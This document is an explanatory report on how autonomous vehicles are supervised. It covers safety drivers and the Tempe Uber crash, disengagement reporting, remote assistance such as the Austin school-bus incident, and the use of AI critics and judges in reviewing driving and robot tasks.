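California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules, requires a test driver to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the road and the car, and be able to take over immediately. Candidates need three years with a valid licence, no more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that injured anyone, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years. Their training must include time behind the wheel with an experienced driver and practice recovering from hazardous situations. The sections on test drivers limit working hours only for drivers of heavy trucks and don't require a second person in the car or a camera that watches the driver.

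Safety drivers must judge how long to wait before taking over. Waiting shows what the car would do on its own, but the driver may then act too late to keep people safe. Wang and Zhou studied ordinary drivers of Level 2 cars following another vehicle and found that disengagements were more likely when "looming", the closing speed divided by the remaining distance, exceeded what a model of human braking predicted. If a car closes at 10 metres a second, looming is 0.2 per second at 50 metres and 0.5 at 20 metres. The finding suggests that people step in when the car lets a gap shrink faster than they would.

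In California, a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a driver, or its heavy trucks for 500,000, before it can apply to test them without one. The application lists the past year's system failures, collisions and hard braking. The company must then cover the same distance without a driver before it can apply to run a commercial service, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

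Fifty thousand miles of driving is enough to expose common faults but far too little to measure serious harm. A car with ten times the human rate of serious-injury crashes would have a 90% chance of driving that far without one, even if the safety driver never intervened.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo SUV with one safety driver aboard, whom Uber called an operator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

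| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; classified as a vehicle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, assumed stationary | Still looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
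| 2.6 | Bicycle, soon predicted to continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; too late to steer around it; braking held back for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

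Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. Instead, it predicted that she would travel along a lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this. Its training course prepared operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

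Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited a second for the hazard to disappear or for the operator to act, without alerting the operator. After that, it braked hard only if doing so would prevent the crash entirely. Uber also had Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever the test software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. That left the operator as the main protection for people when the software made a mistake.

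The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. On the previous loop, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Uber's cabin camera recorded all this, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Even so, they had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones in the year before the crash. Uber fired nine of them and retrained the other nine. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

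An attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the woman, who was in clear view under streetlights. The NTSB calculates that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped before reaching her. That estimate seems cautious, because at the braking force the NTSB used, a car travelling at 44 mph stops in about 70 feet, which would have given the driver about 2.7 seconds to begin braking fully.

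The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to putting the operator first, arguing that 72 routine trips on the same route had made a loss of vigilance inevitable. That overstates the case, since the operator chose to stream a show. But Green's point is more useful for planning road tests than the NTSB's finding of probable cause, because Uber had already caught 18 operators with phones and had good reason to expect that another would stop watching.

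### Attention and reaction time

Researchers usually study takeovers by having the car ask the driver to take control. They measure the takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. In 1,143 takeovers reported from four manufacturers, the average time was 1.14 seconds. An analysis of 520 cases from the research literature gave an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 45 mph, a car covers about 23 metres in 1.14 seconds and 55 metres in 2.72 seconds.

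People take longer to take control of a car in heavy traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues that the review tabulates, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic, a large effect of about 0.9 standard deviations. A phone conversation in light traffic added only 0.18 seconds, or about 0.2 standard deviations. That small delay doesn't show that distraction is harmless for test operators, because a person following a television show can't keep watching the road as a person on a call can.

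Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Wang and Zhou cite a non-emergency experiment in which takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Liang and colleagues warn that a system designed around the average may leave slow responders without enough time to avoid a crash.

All of these measurements start when the car alerts the driver to take over. A safety driver often gets no alert and has to notice the problem unaided. In the Tempe crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late even for a driver who matched the fastest of these average times. Takeover experiments therefore don't test whether drivers notice problems without an alert, which is the part of the job that failed in Tempe.

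The NTSB reviewed research from air traffic control, aviation accidents and simulated industrial plants, which found that people detect a machine's failures less reliably when the machine seldom fails. If a test car needs a takeover once every 20,000 miles, a driver who averages 25 mph would wait about 800 hours for one, or 200 four-hour shifts, with nothing in that time to reward paying attention.

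A better car can leave people no safer during testing if its safety driver pays less attention. Suppose an early version makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and the driver misses 1% of them, so one goes uncorrected. If a later version makes 20 but the driver misses 5%, one still goes uncorrected. These figures are invented, and attention may well fall more slowly than the car improves. Measuring how often drivers actually miss mistakes would require staging failures for working safety drivers after weeks of uneventful driving.

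### Cameras, second operators and lower speeds

Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 with two people in each car. The person in the passenger seat recorded events and watched the road. A camera system monitored the driver's gaze. If the driver looked away for several seconds, it sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. Before the crash, the limit had been ten hours of driving.

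If two operators each independently missed 5% of hazards, only 0.25% would get past both. But two people on the same dull route can get bored together or start talking, and each may count on the other to watch. The passenger also has to warn the driver, which leaves the driver less time to react. The NTSB considers the second operator a valuable layer of protection, which seems right, but its report doesn't measure how many hazards the second person catches.

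A camera that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds might not have helped in the last five seconds before the Tempe crash, because the chime could have come too late. It would have been far more useful on the previous loop, when the driver looked away for 26.5 seconds. A report of that would have given the supervisor a reason to stop the test more than 20 minutes before the crash. Cameras can't detect whether a driver who is facing the road is paying attention to it.

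Uber also cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. With the same braking force, this reduces the braking distance by 69%, however alert the driver is, but the tests no longer cover faster roads.

### Counting disengagements

For about a decade, California published how often safety drivers took control of each company's test cars. The last report under the old rules covers more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), companies counted takeovers prompted by a technical failure or another concern, but left out simulation, driving on private roads or in other states, and services running under a deployment permit.

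The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. People compare them anyway, including the advocacy group behind Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, which published these figures for 2025:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
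| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog used the table to argue that Nuro's technology wasn't ready for robotaxis. By the same logic, Zoox's cars would be three times as good as Waymo's, which few people in the industry would accept. Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which could be due to worse software, harder roads or more cautious drivers.

The choice of roads alone can greatly change the average number of miles per disengagement. Suppose a car has one disengagement every 1,000 miles in a city centre and one every 20,000 miles in the suburbs. If it splits its mileage equally between the two, it averages about 1,900 miles per disengagement. If its operators move 90% of the mileage to the suburbs, the average rises to about 6,900 with the same software.

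Each company also decides for itself what counts as a disengagement, as The Robot Report notes. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) made much the same complaint years earlier. Drivers also differ in how readily they take over. One who grabs the wheel at the first doubt might record 50 takeovers on a route where a more hesitant driver records ten. The car would look five times better with the hesitant driver, even though pedestrians would face more close calls.

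Even one company's figures over time can be misleading. Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement in 2019, according to Claims Journal (2020). Its 2025 figure is only about 45% higher, although the company has built up a large driverless service since then. This is likely because Waymo no longer has to report miles on roads its cars handle well, since those cars now run under a deployment permit. The miles it still reports are probably harder.

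California switched to counting only takeovers that respond to a system failure after companies lobbied for the change, arguing that reporting routine ones was a burden. The new count excludes many uninformative takeovers, but it still relies on judgment. If a driver brakes because the car seems not to have noticed a worker, the company has to decide whether the software was failing or the driver was being careful. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that the change makes new figures harder to compare with old ones.

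Hard braking is easier to define. The DMV's February 2026 proposal covered braking that exceeded 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and cut speed by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. That leaves out slower streets, where many people walk. Permit applicants also only have to report braking in autonomous mode, so an emergency stop by the safety driver may not count.

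### Replaying a takeover

Engineers can check whether a takeover was necessary by rebuilding the scene in a simulator and letting the software keep driving without the human. The simulated collisions in Waymo's 2020 safety data came from such replays.

Suppose a driver takes over at 10 metres a second with a worker 20 metres ahead. In the replay, the software brakes half a second later at 4 metres per second squared and the car stops 2.5 metres short of the worker, so the takeover looks unnecessary. If the software had taken a full second to react, the car would have hit the worker at about 4.5 metres a second. A small error in the simulated reaction time can therefore change whether the takeover looks necessary. The result also depends on a guess about what the worker would have done as the car kept coming.

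The simulations in the NTSB report address a similar question about a real collision. Volvo tested whether its own emergency braking would have prevented the Tempe crash if Uber had left it on. It simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Varying her movement was sensible, but the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided some physical evidence for the result when it drove the same model of Volvo at a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

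Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weaker evidence because Uber had changed the software after the crash and tested it on the same crash that had exposed the faults. The simulation shows that Uber had fixed this failure, but not that the software would brake in time for a pedestrian who behaved differently.

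Replays can correct the count of takeovers only for takeovers that happened. If the driver never notices a hazard and it passes without a collision, there is no takeover to replay.

### Tesla's five-second window

The drivers who supervise Tesla's FSD (Supervised) are mostly ordinary owners who are not trained as test drivers. Tesla's leaders have claimed that driving with it is up to ten times safer than human driving. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the road-safety regulator NHTSA to ask whether it had checked such claims. They objected that Tesla compares different kinds of crashes, and that it compares its new cars with the whole American fleet, which includes old cars with fewer safety features. In the letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they also asked whether Tesla's automatic reporting misses crashes that damage a car's communications.

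Tesla's safety calculations count crashes that happen within five seconds after FSD disengages, whereas the federal crash-reporting order uses a 30-second window. If FSD drifts towards a barrier and the owner takes over, swerves, loses control and crashes eight seconds after the takeover, the crash falls within the federal window but outside Tesla's.

A five-second window probably covers most crashes that follow directly from a takeover. In Wang and Zhou's recordings, the danger tended to peak soon after the system disengaged. But a loss of control can take longer to end in a crash. A 30-second window allows for this, but it also includes crashes unrelated to the system. Tesla could show how much the choice of window matters by publishing its crash counts for both.

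Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin started with safety monitors in the front passenger seat. They wouldn't qualify as test drivers in California, where a test driver must sit in the driver's seat and be able to take over all of the driving immediately. Tesla would have to publish how often the monitors stepped in, and replays of what the cars would otherwise have done, to show how much the monitors affected the service's crash record.

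### Do supervised miles hide problems?

Disengagement figures support Waymo's argument that human supervisors can unconsciously hide a car's faults. When a driver takes over early, the log records the takeover but not whether the car would have crashed or recovered on its own. Even a driver who does nothing can change the test, since a pedestrian may step out after making eye contact with the driver.

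Replaying the moment in simulation can show some of what the car would have done if the safety driver hadn't taken over, but only as accurately as the simulator imitates people. When a driverless car makes a mistake on the road, it can endanger people who never agreed to take part in the test. A safety driver has a chance to protect them, although the Tempe crash shows how easily supervision can fail. Waymo's 174 disengagements in 2025 mean that it still had safety drivers in at least some of its test cars.

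Waymo is right that a good record with a safety driver can't prove that a car is ready to drive alone. Supervised miles are still useful for finding faults, and a fault is much less likely to hurt anybody if someone is ready to brake when it appears. So California's two-stage requirement makes sense, although 50,000 driverless miles are no better than 50,000 supervised ones for measuring rare injuries.

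## What happens when a driverless car asks a remote person for help?

A car with no safety driver usually depends on remote assistance when it gets into difficulty. Much of the public information about this work comes from letters that seven companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, after he asked how they use remote staff.

### From question to answer

Six of the seven companies write that their remote staff can only advise. *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to dispatchers who advise human drivers. Waymo's letter gives the most detail about how a request works.

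Suppose a Waymo car can't determine which lane the cones close. Its software sends a question, and a matching system passes it to an available agent certified for that type of request. In simple cases, the agent answers yes or no, or marks a lane as closed. In the most complex cases, the agent draws a suggested path for the car, according to Waymo. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the agent then becomes available to other cars.

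Waymo writes that its cars sometimes ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a remote agent answers. A car can also reject or delay a suggestion. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited before following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

Other companies divide the work between car and agent differently. A Motional car stops and sends the agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or replaces it, for instance with two lane changes around a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. Aurora's trucks are designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers their request for help.

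Companies call this remote help advice, but it sometimes works more like permission. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that when one of its cars asks for confirmation at a traffic light that has lost power, the car waits until an agent has dealt with the request. The agent therefore decides when the car moves, though the car still controls its own steering and brakes.

### When the remote person drives

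Tesla is the exception among the seven because its remote operators can take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or its own field staff.

Delay matters much more when the operator steers the car than when they give it advice, because they steer by images of where the car was a moment ago. If an image takes 150 milliseconds to arrive and the command takes another 150 to return, a car at 10 mph moves 1.3 metres before it responds, and a car at 2 mph moves 27 centimetres. The operator's reaction time adds to these distances. The delays used here are illustrative, because Tesla gave the senator no figures for its own.

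Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. When a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a remote agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle. Waymo writes that nobody has used the tool outside training.

Remote driving could help when a driverless car blocks an emergency vehicle. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer had to climb into a Waymo car that was blocking an ambulance. It took him nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a parking garage. A remote driver might have moved it sooner. But Aurora argues that if nobody can steer a vehicle remotely, a hacker can't either, which is a strong reason for a truck company not to allow remote driving.

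### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a stopped school bus because a remote agent answered its request for help incorrectly. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

At about 7:55 a.m., the bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of a road with two lanes each way and a turning lane. It was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

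The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and none hit anyone.

Five of those six had human drivers. The sixth, the Waymo car, had stopped as the law requires and set off again only after a person gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB has not published what the agent could see, how long the agent took, or why the answer was wrong. It also hasn't published what the car's software had detected or how much weight the software gave the answer. It's unclear whether the car would have stayed stopped without the answer, since other Waymo cars had passed school buses in Austin and the company had issued a software recall over the problem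 a month earlier.

The NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause. When it opened the investigation in January, it expected to need 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

### What the companies disclosed

The table combines information from the companies' letters with figures they later gave Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, which his office published in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The delays are one-way transmission times and exclude the time a person takes to think.

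| Company | Can a remote person drive? | One-way delay in milliseconds | Stated use of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given | Improving products and policies |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140; 500 at worst | Reviewing and training agents |
| Motional | No | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Safety analysis; possible training data for the cars |
| Nuro | No | 200 | Safety analysis and improvement |
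| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given | Weekly audits, incident review |
| Waymo | No | 150 within the US, 250 from abroad | Audits, incident review |
| Zoox | No | 333 at worst | Audits |

About 70 Waymo agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Roughly half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The most senior agents, who deal with collisions and the police, are all in the United States.

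None of the companies said how often its vehicles receive help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and wrote that the raw number of requests is "not material" to how well its system drives, because the car resolves most requests on its own. It added that requests per mile have fallen. May Mobility argued that figures without a common standard could mislead. Motional gave a share rather than a rate, writing that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%.

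Knowing the number of agents isn't enough to work out how often Waymo's cars ask for help. The cars drive about four million miles a week, or 24,000 miles an hour. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds. If the 70 agents are busy half the time, they answer 4,200 requests an hour, or about one every six miles. If they are busy 5% of the time, the rate is about one request every 57 miles. Both rates would be consistent with what Waymo has disclosed.

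The companies have a point about raw counts, which would make a cautious car look worse than one that guesses, as California's old disengagement reports did. But the senator also asked how often human input changed what the vehicle did. That figure would be much more informative, and a count of wrong answers would be better still. In Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, says she thinks the companies are silent because the figures would reveal how far the cars are from true autonomy.

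### What the senator concluded

Like Cummings, Markey infers that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. In his report, he also objects that Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold local driving licences instead of American ones, and he considers their longer delay dangerous. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was preparing legislation on where agents work, their qualifications, delays and reporting.

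The companies reply that none of this affects collision avoidance, which the car handles by itself. Waymo writes that its overseas agents learn American road rules and that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, examined the programme in 2025. All agents are recertified every six months, and any agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification until they have retrained.

The senator's weakest objection is about delay. His report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The extra 100 milliseconds from using an agent abroad makes little difference when an answer takes several seconds. In Austin, the car was standing still and the agent was in Michigan, so neither the car's motion nor an overseas call centre explains what went wrong.

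His doubt about whether cars will reject bad advice is better founded. Waymo's software is designed to refuse an unsafe path, and it can do so when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. A wrong answer about a bus's signals is harder to catch, because it changes which traffic rule the car applies. If the lane ahead is clear, a check for obstacles won't stop the car from driving on. The incident shows that a car able to refuse advice can still act on a wrong answer, though one incident can't show how often this happens.

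### Checking the human answer

One possible safeguard is for the car to weigh the answer against its own evidence. Suppose its software gives a 90% chance that the bus's signals are active. Agents wrongly answer "No" for 2% of buses with active signals, and correctly answer "No" for 99% of those without. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.15

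In an example with invented numbers, a remote agent is right at least 98% of the time, yet a car that obeyed the agent would still have a 15% chance of passing a bus illegally. This is why the car should not always treat even a reliable agent's answer as final.

The other option is to ask a second person and let the car move only when both answer "No". If two agents each miss active signals 2% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same signal only 0.04% of the time. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because a dark or blurred image is likely to mislead both. The car would also wait needlessly more often. If each agent sees signals that aren't there 1% of the time, the share of needless waits rises from 1% to about 2%.

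Labour could be a bigger problem. If agents are already busy 60% of the time, answering every question twice would take 120% of their time, and the queue would keep growing.

Requests for help backed up in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some also asked remote staff for confirmation. From about 5 pm, requests far exceeded their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars sat at junctions and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

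Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove away by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve the rest. The total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams as well as at dark traffic lights, so it overstates the delays caused by waiting for an answer. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers had to move.

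Waymo has responded by having its cars ask for less confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the confirmation checks date from the company's early deployment, and that its cars will now receive information about power cuts so they can cross dark signals more decisively. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports a different remedy from Cummings, who argued that remote operations need regulation.

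A school bus calls for the opposite approach from a dark junction. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a robotaxi can wait until the bus has closed its door and turned off its signals, whatever reason the car has to move. The law requires it to wait anyway, and the bus soon leaves. So it would make sense to require a second opinion only before a car passes a bus that may be loading. If the fleet needed 1,000 second opinions a day and each took ten seconds, it would lose less than three hours of driving a day in total.

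### Could one wrong answer teach the whole fleet?

A remote person's live answer affects one car for a few moments. If a company also used that answer as a training label, a mistake in it could affect every car that received the next software update.

Of the seven companies, only Motional explicitly connects remote help to training. It wrote in its letter that path plans reviewed by humans "can become high-confidence training data", with the aim of reducing requests and sharing what one car learns across the fleet. Aurora and Nuro say more generally that they use session records to make improvements. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations to train its human agents, and it doesn't keep the raw data streamed to them. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox describe logs and audits but don't mention training labels. There is therefore no public evidence that the "No" from Austin was ever used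 to train a car.

A wrong label does less harm when other labels contradict it. With the −ln *p* penalty used for pedestrian detectors, a model's best output for a set of similar images is the share of them labelled positive. If agents overlook active signals at random in 2% of cases, the model learns to output about 0.98, and the car still stops. But if low sun makes the lights hard to see and 19 out of 20 agents answer "No", the model learns to output 0.05 under those conditions. Because that output is close to 0, the car treats the signals as off and no longer requests help, so no agent gets another chance to notice the mistake.

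A company can guard against this by having someone review the recording later, when no car is waiting for the answer. Footage from a few seconds after the question may show children boarding or the stop arms folding away. Several people could also vote on the label, as people did when relabelling KITTI.

### Sharing a few people among many robots

Robot fleets have the same shortage of human attention. In *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), Hoque and colleagues studied how to divide that attention when people's corrections also train a policy that all the robots share. At each step, the method gives every robot a priority score and assigns the available people to the robots with the highest scores. Robots that have already failed and need resetting come first, followed by those where the shared policy is uncertain or likely to fail.

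The researchers simulated 100 robots, with programs standing in for the human supervisors, and measured the fleet's reward per unit of human effort. Their method achieved up to 8.8 times as much as the alternatives. They also tested it on a block-pushing task with four real robot arms and two remote people. A later system, Sirius-Fleet (2024), predicts failures and adjusts its threshold for requesting help as the robots improve.

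Scoring each robot separately can go wrong when robots block one another. In San Francisco, some stranded robotaxis were blocking others, and Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival, or even of each car's uncertainty, could spend time on a car that can't move because others are in its way.

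Some robot makers are more open than the car companies about using remote work for training. When 1X began selling NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, in 2025, it told buyers they could book a company expert to guide the robot through chores it didn't know, and the robot would learn from the session. Coco, which at first had people steer its delivery robots remotely, set up a research laboratory the same year to use the data its fleet had collected. In both cases the remote person controls the robot's movements, so the recording is a full demonstration that a policy can imitate, whereas a remote assistant who answers "No" to a car's question provides a single label.

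## Can AI models take over the reviewer's work?

Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 160,000 hours of driving, which would take 4,000 full-time reviewers to watch once. Waymo therefore gives most of this work to an automated critic, a model that reviews driving and flags faults. The safety of this approach depends on which faults the critic misses.

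### Waymo's critic

In the cycle Waymo describes, the critic goes through the logs of driverless trips and flags poor driving, such as approaching cones too fast. The system then generates better alternatives, and the driving model trains on them. The retrained model drives in simulation, where the critic checks whether the fault is gone. Waymo releases the new version only if it finds no unreasonable risk under its safety framework.

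Nobody has to demonstrate the slower approach, which matters because Waymo now has far more driverless miles than manual ones, so most flagged events have no human recording to copy. Waymo says its engineers can concentrate on the most complex cases and that expert judgment still contributes to each release decision. These descriptions are the company's own and include no figures for the faults the critic misses or the false alarms it raises.

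Waymo adapts the driving model, the simulator and the critic from a single large model. Xiaomi's system in *DriveFoundry* (2026) similarly uses one shared network to propose manoeuvres, predict their consequences and estimate their value. A separate rule-based module removes manoeuvres that break fixed limits. When the system fails, a model drafts new annotations and experts correct them.

### Labels without annotators

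Models can save people many hours of labelling. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) had general vision-language models label 70,000 street images. They estimate that people would need about 2,500 hours to draw the 1.29 million bounding boxes. The fastest model took 19 minutes on one graphics processor, for 29 cents.

A small detector trained on the human labels scored 43.4 out of 100, compared with 27.1 on the quickest model's labels and 29.8 on the best automatic ones. Scores fell much further for some vulnerable road users. With human labels, the detector scored 31.3 for riders and 32.0 for motorcycles, but with nine automatic settings it never scored above 4.4 for either. Some settings left these classes entirely unlabelled. Griffin and colleagues think more descriptive class names would probably help.

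At Aurora, a model first estimates a vehicle's dimensions, and a person then finishes the 3D box around it. Chen, Khaitan and Djuric (2026), in *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information*, used vision-language models to identify a vehicle's make, model and generation from photographs and supply its factory dimensions. The best vision-language model had an average error of 26 centimetres in length and 8 in width, compared with 30 and 12 for a simpler method that was given the type of vehicle. When another vehicle blocked the view, the model's dimensions were sometimes better than the annotator's first attempt.

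Agreement with human labels is therefore an imperfect test. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place in widely used datasets, with fast-moving objects the worst affected. A car travelling at 25 metres a second moves 2.5 metres during one turn of a lidar that sweeps ten times a second.

*Drones as Annotators* (Zhu, Wang and Feng, 2026) describes automatic labels made by combining a drone's view with lidar on the ground. The human annotators had also used the drone's detections, so their labels could share mistakes with the automatic ones. For a more independent check, the team also drove a car of known size through the junction and worked out its position from its own lidar. The result supported the accuracy of the automatic labels, but the check used only one car and the method covers only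 vehicles.

### Models as judges

Judging whether a robot completed its task is simpler than judging a drive, and models can do it cheaply. *AutoEval* (2025) reports that automatic testing on real robots cut evaluators' time by more than 99%, with some errors in detecting success and resetting the scene. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a model that judges an attempt from ten frames, plus final views from other cameras if available. Computing costs about 19 cents per 1,000 judgments.

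On 268 new attempts by a familiar type of robot, RoboJev had a balanced accuracy of 95.2%, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. On 459 attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, this fell to 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% of the model Chen started from. In a third test, on 200 public videos, a human reviewer found 65 too ambiguous to label, and RoboJev's accuracy on the other 135 was 93.3%.

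A judge's errors can also distort a comparison between robots. The model judge in *OSCAR* (2026) agreed with people on 78 of 100 real-robot clips, which showed 50 successes and 50 failures. It rejected 17 of the successes and passed 5 of the failures. The paper concludes that the judge under-reports success, but with these error rates it would over-report success for a robot that rarely succeeds. If a robot succeeds in 900 of 1,000 attempts, the judge would count 604 successes. If it succeeds in only 100, the judge would count 156, and 90 of those would be failures.

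General-purpose AI models have done poorly as driving critics. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) had people mark whether short clips of unusual human driving were reasonable, then measured how often a critic scored a reasonable clip above an unreasonable one. GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time and Gemini 3.1 did so 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models have since replaced both.

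The team's own critic scored 79%. It chooses which written rules apply to a scene, and ordinary software calculates whether the car followed them. For example, it can ignore the lane-keeping rule when a car moves over to avoid a construction zone. A smaller version of the critic scored 78% with the rule calculations and 69% without them. But the critic can also ignore the collision rule by mistake, and then a collision would not lower the car's score.

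Figures for agreement with human preferences also need a baseline. *DriveCritic* reports 76% agreement on 1,166 pairs of trajectories, all labelled by one of its authors. That author preferred the human driver's path in 912 pairs, so always choosing the human's path would have scored 78%. On a cleaned subset of 862 pairs, choosing the path closest to the human's scored 70.5%, while the critic built by Sun and colleagues scored 82.8%. This improvement was measured only in open-loop tests.

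Training an evaluator on human scores still takes a lot of human time at the start. For *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), ten annotators spent more than 930 hours scoring computer-generated driving videos for realism, physical plausibility, consistency and safe behaviour. The team then used the resulting 26,808 scores, with written reasons, to train a model to do the same job. They report strong agreement between the model and people on videos from a generator not used in its training.

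### Deciding when to help

UniIntervene++, from Lin and colleagues, takes over much of the work of supervising a robot arm in training. At each decision point, a scheduler chooses one of three controllers. The first is the policy being trained. The second steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the third runs a structured plan for the task, such as reopening the gripper after it misses a ring.

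The scheduler learns a Q-value for each choice and picks the highest. Its reward includes small penalties for using help and for taking a long time, so it learns to hand back control when the policy can manage. The system also occasionally makes the policy work without automated help for a while, because good help could otherwise hide how well the policy performs.

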